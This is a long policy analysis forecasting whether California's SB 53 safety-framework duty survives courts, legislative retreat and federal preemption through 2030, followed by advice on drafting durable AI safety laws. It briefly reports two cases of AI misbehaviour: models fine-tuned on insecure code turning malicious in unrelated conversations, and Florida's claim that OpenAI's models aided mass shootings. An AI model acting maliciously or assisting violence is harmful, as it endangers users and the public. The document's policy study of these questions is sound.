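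About half of the challenged federal rules that reached a ruling lost at least in part, but state disclosure laws are a closer comparison. Three that required companies to report judgments have lost in court, at least temporarily: California's requirements for content-moderation reports, risk reports under its design code, and reports on climate-related financial risk. Two that required mainly facts, about algorithmic prices and training data, are still in force. SB 53's framework contains both judgments and facts, so a 60 percent chance of at least a partial loss seems reasonable if a case reaches a ruling.

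Four of the six state laws in NetChoice's recent appeals are enforceable again, which suggests that many losses don't last. But the Ninth Circuit has kept the design code's risk reports blocked since 2024, and those reports resemble SB 53's framework more closely than an age check does. If two-thirds of losses last until the forecast date, the risk from courts is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.67, or about 12 percent over three years.

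The California legislature seems unlikely to weaken the duty. Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, now thinks it was a mistake to settle for that narrower law, Pho reports. In 2026, after years of injunctions against its design code, the legislature replaced the code with a similar but stricter law, which the governor signed in September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Because a repeal can come with a stricter replacement, a forecast question shouldn't count every repeal as a loss.

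California does sometimes roll back its rules, though. WilmerHale also describes a new law that ends people's right to sue under part of the state's wiretapping statute. A new governor takes office in January 2027 and may be more worried about losing AI companies. A 2 percent annual hazard, or 6 percent over three years, allows for the chance of a rollback.

Federal preemption is the hardest risk to estimate. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC isn't neutral, since it has opposed every federal attempt since December 2025, but courts rejected the FCC's attempt to override state net neutrality laws, which supports its view. Nearly all of the risk therefore comes from Congress.

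Suppose there is a 45 percent chance that Congress passes a law on frontier AI by 2030, and a 45 percent chance that such a law displaces SB 53's publishing duty. The chance of losing the duty this way is then about 20 percent. Both 45 percent estimates are mostly judgment. Recent accidents have made a federal law more likely, and AI executives met with President Trump in September to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation. But a Democratic Congress might let states keep stricter rules, and earlier attempts at preemption have failed.

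The timing of federal preemption also matters. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would block state laws for only three years. If Congress passed it this month and the three years began at once, California could enforce its duty again just before the forecast date. If Congress passed it in 2027, the answer would be no, because the duty would still be blocked on that date.

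| Route | Low | Central | High | Central annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling, or a promise made to end a suit | 5% | 12% | 25% | 4.2% |
| Legislative retreat | 3% | 6% | 15% | 2.0% |
| Federal preemption | 9% | 20% | 36% | 7.2% |
| Chance that the duty survives in full | 84% | 66% | 41% | |

The central estimate is 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.80, or 66 percent. The three risks are unlikely to all be at their highest or lowest values together, so a reasonable range is about 50 to 80 percent. Varying only the risk of preemption gives results between 53 and 75 percent, while varying only the risk from courts gives results between 56 and 71 percent. Further research should probably focus on Congress.

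### Partial losses and replacements

The chance that California ends up with no safety frameworks is lower than the 34 percent chance of losing something, because some of those losses would be small and Congress might replace the duty it displaced.

The House draft includes a federal disclosure duty, and Democrats would probably insist on something similar. Suppose three-fifths of the scenarios with preemption include such a duty. Suppose three-quarters of the losses in court or the legislature are partial, since judges often block only some provisions and federal injunctions now usually protect only the parties to the suit.

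| State of the duty on January 1, 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| California can enforce all of it | 66% |
| Federal law has replaced it with a similar duty | 12% |
| A court or the legislature has removed part of it or exempted some companies | 10% |
| Federal law has displaced it without a similar duty | 8% |
| A court or the legislature has removed all of it | 4% |

On these numbers, there is an 88 percent chance that most large developers will still have a legal duty to publish something like a safety framework. That is the relevant figure for whether the public will still get this information, while the 66 percent applies to whether SB 53 itself will remain intact.

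Neither figure accounts for frameworks becoming vaguer without any legal change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices California makes as it begins to implement the law. If the state accepts a few general paragraphs as a framework, the answer to the forecast question will still be yes, although the duty will have lost much of its force.

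### Updating on the Ninth Circuit's ruling

The Ninth Circuit could rule at any time on xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the training-data law. The ruling will be evidence of how judges in California are likely to treat SB 53, though it won't decide whether SB 53 is valid.

Call SB 53 "vulnerable" if a court that ruled on the framework duty would block or narrow at least part of it. The starting estimate is 60 percent. Now suppose the Ninth Circuit would rule for xAI on free speech with probability 25 percent if SB 53 is vulnerable, but only 5 percent if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after such a ruling:

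(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.17 = 88 percent

What a California win would mean for SB 53 depends on the judges' reasoning. They might uphold AB 2013 under the lenient test for factual disclosures, which would be a good sign for other transparency laws. Or they might rule only that xAI hadn't produced enough evidence, which they could do just as easily whether or not SB 53 is vulnerable.

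| Ninth Circuit ruling | Probability if SB 53 is vulnerable | Probability if it isn't | New chance that it is vulnerable | New chance of a timely challenge | New chance that the duty survives in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For xAI on free speech | 25% | 5% | 88% | 50% | 53% |
| For California under the lenient test | 25% | 45% | 45% | 15% | 72% |
| For California because of thin evidence | 50% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 66% |

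The second-to-last column changes because a win for xAI would encourage other challengers, while a clear loss would discourage them. The last column keeps the risks from Congress and the legislature fixed. If xAI won only on trade secrets or vagueness, that outcome would need its own row, with a smaller change than a free speech win.

Before the ruling arrives, a forecaster can check numbers like these by comparing their weighted average with the original forecast. The three outcomes have probabilities of 17, 33 and 50 percent, and the risk from courts after each would be 29, 5 and 12 percent. The weighted average is about 12.5 percent, close to the original forecast of 12 percent. If the average were 20 percent, the forecaster would already expect to raise the estimate, and should raise it now.

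Judge Forrest's question at the hearing, about the limits of California's power, is weaker evidence. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, compared models trained with and without transcripts of Supreme Court arguments. The transcripts greatly improved predictions of votes by Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly improved them for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A forecaster who doesn't know how a particular judge's questions relate to her votes shouldn't change a forecast much because of one question.

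### Risks that move together

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. If each state has a 12 percent chance of losing in court and the results are independent, the chance that all three lose is 0.17 percent.

But the three laws could all lose for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that courts come to apply strict scrutiny to safety disclosures. If they do, each law has a 40 percent chance of losing. Otherwise, each has a 5 percent chance. The risk to any one law is still 12 percent, but the chance that all three lose rises to 1.3 percent, more than seven times what it would be if the cases were independent. One act of Congress could also displace all three, so preemption is a much greater threat to the whole group than separate lawsuits.

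The routes to a loss can also overlap. If the risks from courts and Congress are independent, the duty would suffer both losses 2.4 percent of the time. If the same political and legal pressures drive both, the losses might coincide 6 percent of the time. SB 53's chance of surviving in full would then be 70 percent instead of 66, because the losses would occur together more often, leaving more cases with neither.

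A serious AI accident would change all three risks. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. An accident that killed people would probably make legislators even less willing to weaken the duty, and would give the state better evidence to show a court. But it would also make Congress more likely to act, and a federal law, even a much stricter one, might displace SB 53.

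Suppose such an accident has a 25 percent chance of happening early enough to affect the forecast, and it would raise the chance of a federal law to 70 percent.

| | Serious accident | No serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from courts | 8% | 13% |
| Risk from the legislature | 2% | 7% |
| Risk from federal preemption | 32% | 16% |
| Chance that SB 53's duty survives in full | 62% | 68% |

An accident could therefore make SB 53's own duty slightly less likely to survive, while making it more likely that developers face some binding safety duty. Whether an accident hurts or helps SB 53's duty depends on how likely Congress is to displace state laws afterward. If Congress instead let states go further, the duty would be more likely to survive.

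### How well anyone can predict courts

Researchers have tested predictions of the US Supreme Court's decisions more than those of any other American court. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman 2016) describes a model that used only information available before each decision. It correctly predicted 70.2 percent of case outcomes from 1816 to 2015, compared with 67.5 percent for guessing the most common result of the previous ten terms. Under Chief Justice Roberts, the model lost much of its advantage over simple rules.

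Blackman also founded FantasySCOTUS, a league in which people predict the Court's decisions. He recalls in Reason that its best players got up to 85 percent of cases right, and he thinks the Court has since become more predictable.

Stiglitz trained a language model on earlier Supreme Court cases and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 82 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 76 percent for the FantasySCOTUS crowd and 73 percent for always guessing that the Court would reverse the lower court. The Court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the model beat the crowd by only three or four cases. The crowd was better at predicting individual justices' votes.

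General-purpose models have more trouble. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case from the following term. Much of the models' apparent skill at predicting votes came from relying on the justices' usual ideological alignment. They predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court then decided on narrow technical grounds. Newer models may do better, but the same error could affect forecasts of AI cases, which judges have also often decided on delay, standing or thin evidence.

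A challenge to SB 53 would start in an ordinary trial court, so a study of civil cases is more relevant. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) used the court record of 102,721 cases to predict whether each would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. Its model was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always guessing the most common outcome. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90 percent chance, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but it reached that level of confidence for only about one filing in twenty.

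The cases were about matters such as injuries, contracts and bankruptcy, not the constitutionality of statutes. Still, federal cases and cases with a company on either side were harder to predict, and a suit over SB 53 would probably be a federal case involving a company. The five most useful pieces of information were all about how similar earlier cases had ended. After the researchers accounted for the length of the case, forecasts didn't generally become more certain as more documents arrived. Finding better comparisons is therefore probably a better use of time than reading every new motion.

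Forecasters often use the Brier score to judge probabilities such as 66 percent, since accuracy alone can't show whether those probabilities are any good. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and lower scores are better. A 66 percent forecast scores 0.12 if the answer is yes and 0.44 if it is no.

Stiglitz's model scored 0.17 on justices' votes, compared with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal. That comparison is too easy, because the justices voted to reverse 65 percent of the time, and a forecaster who always gave reversal a 65 percent chance would have scored 0.23 without knowing anything about the cases. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the general point that a constant forecast can score well when one outcome is much more common.

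*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects scores for forecasts of world events. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, scored 0.096, members of the public scored 0.121, and the best language models of 2024 scored between 0.122 and 0.136. Those models are now badly out of date. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) warns against directly comparing scores from different sets of questions, because some sets are harder. None of these scores measures how well anyone can predict what will happen to a state law three years ahead.

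If SB 53's duty falls, that won't prove the 66 percent forecast wrong, because a good forecaster expects about a third of such duties to lose at least part of their force. Testing the method requires many questions about different duties and states. Even 30 questions provide less evidence than their number suggests if one act of Congress could settle most of them.

### Common errors

Some mistakes are visible in the forecast or the forecaster's notes long before the result is known.

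| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the chance that nobody sues | The forecast for a new law is close to NetChoice's early success rate of 90 percent |
| Treating every court loss as permanent | The chance that a court ever blocks the law equals the chance that it is blocked on the forecast date |
| Counting one fact twice | Rough treatment of similar laws raises the starting rate, then appears again as a reason to raise it further |
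| Following headlines | The estimate moves as much after a ruling on thin evidence as after one on free speech |
| Letting hopes set the number | Supporters and opponents cite the same cases but give very different probabilities, and neither can name the step where they disagree |
| Claiming skill without a baseline | The forecaster reports 73 percent accuracy on a Supreme Court term in which always guessing "reverse" does equally well |
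| False precision | The forecast is 66.2 percent, although its largest input could plausibly be 9 or 36 percent |

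## How to draft an AI safety law that lasts

A legislature can lower some of the risks in a forecast by drafting the law carefully. The estimate for SB 53 assumed a 60 percent chance that a court ruling on the publishing duty would block at least part of it. If better drafting had cut that to 30 percent, the risk from courts would fall from 12 percent to 6, and the duty's chance of surviving in full until 2030 would rise from 66 percent to 71. The gain is small because most of the risk comes from Congress. Careful drafting can help more with duties that are more open to challenge, such as limits on what a model may say.

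### Choosing what to require

The main defense against a compelled-speech claim is to require facts instead of judgments. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to also connect each disclosure to an AI product, especially where it could help customers evaluate a model. There is some support for that advice in xAI's case, where the judge decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because people could use the training-data summaries to compare models on the market.

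The drawback is that a developer can report true facts that reveal little. For example, nobody can tell whether a model is safe from the number of hours testers spent on it. A legislature can partly make up for this by having a state office study the facts and publish its own conclusion. The First Amendment limits what a state can make a company say, but it generally leaves the state free to give its own opinion. The office would need technical staff, who are expensive and hard to hire.

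Sending reports to a regulator instead of publishing them removes most of the trade-secret problem and some of the speech problem. Confidentiality isn't enough by itself, because the risk reports under California's design code were confidential and the Ninth Circuit still blocked them. It also keeps outside researchers from checking a developer's work, and nobody outside the regulator would notice if it started accepting vaguer reports. A legislature could reduce both problems by requiring developers to send the full report to the regulator and publish a short factual list.

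Rules on conduct, such as a duty to secure model weights or run a test, avoid much of the free-speech argument that threatens limits on a model's outputs. Mark and Scher list several cases in which courts upheld rules on software, including nuclear simulation programs and files for making untraceable guns, mostly because the government was regulating what the software did. They also give the best objection, which is that a language model does nearly everything by producing text, so a test for dangerous behavior may be a test for dangerous text. Retraining a model to pass a safety test might also change how it answers other questions. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models sometimes became malicious in unrelated conversations.

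A drafter can answer part of this objection by limiting the test to a narrow class of dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Mark and Scher suggest modeling the tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety policies, which would help a state argue that the rule is narrow. But if the statute refers to those policies, companies could weaken the legal duty by rewriting them. Copying the useful parts into the law would be safer.

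### Specific text and a record for court

Specific text protects a law against claims that it is vague or that an agency exceeded its power. The FCC's trouble with "impair" shows what can happen when the text isn't specific. Illinois's SB 315 has numerical thresholds for deaths and damage but leaves some important terms undefined. Akerman points to "single incident," "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight." The law also covers model conduct that would be murder if a human had committed it, but it's unclear whether that includes helping a person kill, which the legislature could settle by adding a sentence.

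Detailed statutes also take effect without waiting for an agency to write rules, and Mark and Scher worry that federal rulemaking is too slow for AI. But legislators have to settle more disputes to pass a detailed law, and they have to amend it whenever a detail goes out of date. If they leave a decision to an agency, they should expressly give the agency discretion over it. In Goodwin and Holm's count, agencies won nearly every case in which the judge found that Congress had intended to give them discretion.

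The legislature should prepare a record for court, because intermediate scrutiny requires the state to justify a law with evidence. The record should describe actual incidents, estimate the cost of compliance and explain why a milder rule wouldn't work. A court struck down the FCC's customer-privacy rule in 1999 for lack of such evidence, and the FCC successfully defended a similar rule ten years later.

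A careless legislative record can help a law's challengers. xAI quoted the state senate's analysis of AB 2013 to argue that the law was really aimed at bias in training data. The judge rejected the argument because the quoted passage summarized a supporter's testimony and nothing in the law required disclosures about bias. A bill analysis should therefore separate what advocates hope a law will do from what it requires. Legislators can't hide a bad motive this way, though, because challengers can also quote speeches and emails.

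### Severability and fallback clauses

Baude (2023) points out in *Severability First Principles* that courts already presume the rest of a law survives when one part falls, so a general severability clause often adds little. Specifying which parts depend on each other is more useful. The trial judge blocked the rest of California's design code partly because the law tied its 90-day period for fixing violations to the risk reports. The drafters could have prevented this by putting the period in its own section and stating that the other duties didn't depend on it.

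A fallback clause provides a substitute for any part of a law that a court strikes down. Michael Dorf's 2007 article "Fallback Law" examines these clauses. The best-known example is from 1985, when Congress gave an official called the Comptroller General a central role in automatic budget cuts. Congress also included a backup procedure under which it would vote on the cuts itself. The following year, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court held the official's role unconstitutional and put the backup into effect.

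An AI law could require a developer to publish its test results and, if a court blocked that, to send them to a regulator in confidence. If this backup duty started only after a final ruling, a preliminary injunction could leave developers under neither duty for years. Because federal injunctions now usually protect only the companies that sued, the backup should apply to each company that wins an injunction, while the original duty continues for the others.

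A legislature can misuse these clauses to threaten judges. *Coercing the Judiciary, Hypothetically and Kansas-Style* (Dorf, 2015) describes a Kansas law that would have eliminated funding for the state's courts if they struck down a separate law reorganizing them. Dorf thinks such a threat is invalid because a judge who fears losing funding isn't impartial. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the reorganization anyway, and the legislature dropped the threat. An honest fallback has a smaller drawback. Judges may be more willing to strike down a duty if they know something will replace it.

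### Deadlines and a single court

The Clean Air Act shows how Congress can limit repeated challenges to an agency's rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative proceedings and judicial review* (2015), a challenger has 60 days after the EPA publishes a national rule to sue, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the case. The challenger can generally raise only objections that someone made during the public comment period. A company that misses the deadline can't challenge the rule when the EPA tries to enforce it. If new grounds for a challenge arise later, a challenger has 60 days from then to sue.

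Without a special deadline, most federal rules are open to challenge for much longer. The usual limit is six years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024) explains how the Supreme Court changed when that period starts. Most appeals courts had counted from the date of the rule. The Federal Reserve issued a rule on debit card fees in 2011, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2014. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, joined a challenge to the rule in 2021. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the six years start when the rule injures the plaintiff. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that agencies could now be "sued in perpetuity", since there will always be new companies.

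In August 2025 a federal judge canceled the entire debit card rule but suspended his order during the appeal to keep the market regulated, according to Cooley's *District Court Vacates Regulation II’s Debit Card Interchange Fee Standard* (2025). The truck stop had sued because it thought the cap on fees was too high. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Files Amicus Brief in Support of the U.S. District Court* announced that the senator who wrote the underlying law agreed with the judge. A strict deadline for suing would have blocked this suit too, so deadlines can also protect weak rules.

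*Corner Post* doesn't affect deadlines that Congress writes into a particular statute, but a deadline alone may not be enough to prevent later challenges. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a 60-day limit for challenging FCC orders didn't stop a company from disputing the agency's reading of the law in a later enforcement case. The Clean Air Act prevents this by expressly barring review in enforcement proceedings, and a federal AI law would need similar wording.

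*Time Bars for Administrative Procedure Claims After Corner Post* proposes a milder limit. Challengers would have six years from the date of a rule to contest how an agency made it, but could still argue later that the rule exceeds the statute. Its example is Halliburton, which challenged a 1975 tax regulation after the government denied it a refund in 2022, arguing in part that officials had dismissed an industry comment too quickly 47 years earlier. A new company loses little if it can't make that kind of argument. It is more serious to stop the company from arguing that an agency never had the power to regulate it, and the majority in *McLaughlin* thought that would be unfair.

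A short deadline may also encourage lawsuits, since a company that would have waited to see how an agency applied a rule has to sue at once or lose the right to challenge it. The Clean Air Act's deadline covers only rules, so under a similar one a developer could still argue that the statute itself is unconstitutional.

States have less room to use these devices. A state can set a short deadline for challenges to its agencies' rules in its own courts, but it can't keep a developer from bringing a constitutional claim in federal court. A 60-day limit would thus protect the rules New York's AI office writes more than the RAISE Act itself. A state can also leave several months between enactment and the start date, which makes a last-minute request for an injunction look less urgent, as a Minnesota judge found in xAI's case. But an appeals court later granted xAI the injunction, so the advantage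 is modest, and the public waits longer for protection.

### Penalties, enforcers and money

Penalties are safest from a *Jarkesy* claim if the government has to prove the violation in court, as the three state AI safety laws already require. That makes enforcement slower, and a company can profit from the delay. A legislature can reduce the incentive to delay by letting the court add interest to the penalty from the date of the violation.

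The statute should also specify how to count violations, which SB 53 does not do. Suppose it sets a penalty of $200,000 for each day a safety framework is missing, up to 1 percent of the developer's annual revenue. A 100-day breach would cost a very large developer $20 million, while a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay at most $5 million. A precise formula could save years of argument, though a large penalty gives the developer more reason to fight the case.

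If only the attorney general can enforce a law, penalties stay predictable, but one official can end enforcement. Adding a second public enforcer, such as large cities' lawyers, would make that less likely. Letting the public sue would add many more enforcers, but Illinois's biometric privacy law shows how large damages can push a legislature to weaken the law.

Texas used private lawsuits to make its 2021 abortion law hard to challenge in court. Only private citizens could enforce the law, so clinics had almost no officials to sue in advance, and the Supreme Court let it stay in effect. An AI law could copy this design, but keeping judges from reviewing a rule would protect it even if it was unconstitutional. Any state could use the same method against speech or gun ownership. A legislature that thinks its safety law is valid should let courts review it.

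Drafters can easily overlook funding for the state's legal defense. A state that loses a federal free speech case usually has to pay the challenger's lawyers as well as its own. But in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a challenger who has won only a preliminary injunction gets no fees if the state then repeals the law and ends the case. A state that loses an early ruling can therefore save money by repealing the law, even if it would have won on appeal.

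A dedicated fund would make that less tempting. Charging each of a dozen developers $400,000 a year would raise $4.8 million annually for lawyers and technical experts, and would cost even the smallest developer less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. The statute should set the formula for the charge, to avoid the kind of procedural challenge that Meta and TikTok won over their EU supervision fees. Developers would dislike paying for the lawyers who oppose them, and a state might prefer to use general tax revenue.

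### Parallel laws, federal standards and liability

Passing a policy in several states helps it survive if one law is struck down, but the protection is weaker if every state copies the same clause. If a court rejects California's wording, challengers will use that ruling against New York and Illinois. States could use different legal tools but keep the same definitions, so that developers need only one compliance system. One state might require publication and another confidential reports. A third could put safety terms in its own contracts for AI services, since the dormant Commerce Clause generally doesn't restrict a state acting as a buyer. But those terms would apply only to companies that want the state's business.

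A federal minimum standard that let states go further would add another layer of protection. Illinois has prepared for one by letting developers satisfy SB 315 through equivalent federal requirements. Akerman notes that a developer that broke those requirements would still violate Illinois law, so the state's attorney general might enforce a federal standard that federal officials were ignoring. Such a standard would be hard to get through Congress because many companies that support federal rules want them to replace state ones.

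Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue for federal primacy in an article published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They build on Frazier's point that developers can't train a separate model for each state, adding that a small change in training to comply with one state's law can alter the model's answers for people in the other 49, who have no vote in that state. They compare such a law to Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1981 because of its effect on interstate traffic. They also argue that small companies can't afford the lawyers they need to follow conflicting state rules.

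Frazier and Thierer want Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, set guidelines similar to the California and New York laws. States would keep their civil rights and consumer protection laws and decide how their own governments use AI.

This is a good argument against a state rule on how to train models, but it is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a developer can publish largely the same framework in both states and the laws exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. Federal guidelines also bind nobody unless Congress makes them mandatory. A federal statute would end the dispute over interstate commerce, but if it overrode state laws, one court loss or hostile administration could weaken the only rule left.

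Liability could still constrain AI developers if courts or Congress remove AI-specific duties. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI under its consumer protection laws, claiming among other things that the company's models had aided mass shootings. Because these laws cover every business, they are harder to challenge as rules aimed at AI or speech, though a developer can still raise free speech as a defense. Frazier and Thierer would leave such laws in place, which suggests they might survive even if Congress displaced SB 53.

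Courts award damages only after someone has been hurt, and a catastrophe could cost more than a company is worth. Congress has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957 by requiring plant operators to carry insurance. An insurer that faced a large payout would have its own reason to inspect an AI developer's safeguards. But it would have very little data for setting a price, and might refuse to cover the worst accidents.

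### Rewriting a weak clause

Suppose a bill contains this duty:

> A developer shall publish each year an assessment of the harmful outputs its models may produce and of whether its safeguards are adequate.

A developer would have to decide what counts as "harmful" and "adequate", then publish its opinion. A sturdier version might read:

> (a) Within 30 days after first offering a covered model to customers in this state, a large developer shall file a confidential report with the Office. The report shall list each test the developer ran of the model's ability to give instructions for making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with the test's date, the model version, the hours worked by outside testers, and the score. (b) If the developer ran no such test, the developer shall state that in the report. (c) The developer shall publish the name and date of each test. While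 a court order bars the state from enforcing this subsection against a developer, the Office shall publish the total number of tests that all developers reported. (d) This section does not require a developer to state an opinion or change what a model produces.

| Change | Threat it answers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Names four kinds of weapon instead of "harmful outputs" | Vagueness; taking sides on a disputed subject | Leaves out cyberattacks and other dangers |
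| Asks for dates, hours and scores instead of whether safeguards are "adequate" | Compelled opinions | Nobody has to say whether the model is safe |
| Applies once a developer offers the model to customers | The claim that the report has no link to commerce | Misses models that a company uses only internally |
| Sends the details to an office | Loss of trade secrets | The public sees only a list |
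| Has the office publish totals if a court blocks the public list | A gap during an injunction | Readers can't compare companies |
| Says that no opinion or change to outputs is necessary | A broad reading of the clause by a challenger or official | The state can't later use the clause to demand safer models |

A developer could comply with this clause by reporting that it had run no tests. The bill therefore needs a duty to test in a separate section, which would survive if a court struck down the reporting duty. Judges could still strike down the rewritten clause if they limited the lenient Zauderer test to misleading advertising and then found reporting even these facts too burdensome. But a list of dates and scores would be much easier for the state to defend than a demand for opinions.

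### Whether durability is worth the cost

Most of these changes also make the law less demanding. Akerman calls SB 315 "intentionally modest" and expects it to last partly for that reason. A legislature could easily go too far and write a law so mild that no company would bother to challenge it.

Suppose a strict duty would prevent 40 percent of serious AI incidents and has a 50 percent chance of surviving in court, while a mild duty would prevent 15 percent and has a 90 percent chance. The strict duty would prevent 20 percent on average and the mild one 13.5 percent, so the strict duty is the better choice even though courts are far more likely to strike it down. It remains better as long as its chance of survival is above about 34 percent. If the law also includes the mild duty as a fallback that applies when the strict one is struck down, the average rises to about 27 percent.

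These numbers don't include the damage that a loss in court can do to other laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that an ill-designed statute may "create precedent that makes better statutes harder to sustain". A state should therefore be more willing to risk including a duty if a ruling against it would be based on that law's own wording than if a loss could produce a broad ruling on compelled speech.

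Precise text also goes out of date, as the computing thresholds in SB 53 and SB 315 could. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using only about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

A legislature could let an agency lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten each year if it publishes evidence that smaller models have reached a listed dangerous ability. A limited power like this is easier to defend than a general instruction to regulate dangerous AI. But it still gives companies a new decision to challenge each year, and an agency that fears lawsuits may never use it.

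Some ways of making a law last would also limit later voters. A legislature normally can't stop its successors from repealing a law, but California voters can pass a law that the legislature may amend only on terms the voters set. In 2020 they approved privacy rules that legislators can change by majority vote only to further the measure's purposes. An AI safety ballot initiative could work the same way. It would be much harder to weaken under industry pressure, but also harder to correct if it proved useless or harmful. That is a serious problem when so little is known about which safety measures work.

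### Scheduled review

A scheduled review lets legislators correct a law without waiting for a lawsuit or an accident. The safest kind keeps the old rule in force until someone replaces it. For example, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years. The agency often misses the deadline, but the old standards continue to apply.

A sunset clause, which ends a law unless the legislature renews it, is much riskier. If a law came up for renewal every three years and had an 80 percent chance of passing each time, it would have only a 51 percent chance of surviving three votes. Opponents would have to block only one of them. Several surveillance powers under the Patriot Act ended in 2020 because Congress failed to agree on renewing them. A sunset makes sense for an experimental duty that ought to end unless it proves useful, but not for one that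 guards against a rare catastrophe, because years without an accident could make the duty look unnecessary.

Reviews also give companies regular chances to lobby, so a law needs supporters after it passes. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major federal reforms after they passed. He found that reforms tended to last if they broke up the institutions that had supported the old policy and gave companies or other groups reasons to invest in the new one. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left Congress's tax-writing process much as it was, and legislators soon added new ones.

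Patashnik also counted the 1990 system for trading sulfur pollution permits as a success, because power companies had invested in it. A court rejected a related EPA rule in 2008, and the national permit market had nearly collapsed by 2012 under the rules that followed. Pollution stayed far lower than before, partly because companies had already installed equipment to reduce it. Such investment may therefore be more effective at preserving a law's results than at keeping the law itself in force.

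Illinois's SB 315 is the state AI safety law most likely to create this kind of support, because developers will have to pay outside auditors every year from 2028. Those auditors will train staff and build businesses that depend on the requirement. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed the bill, told legislators that the state doesn't yet have the standards or qualified evaluators to make audits work. If the group is right, Illinois could end up with an industry that defends the audits whether or not they make AI safer. A review should therefore check how many serious problems the auditors found and whether developers fixed them.
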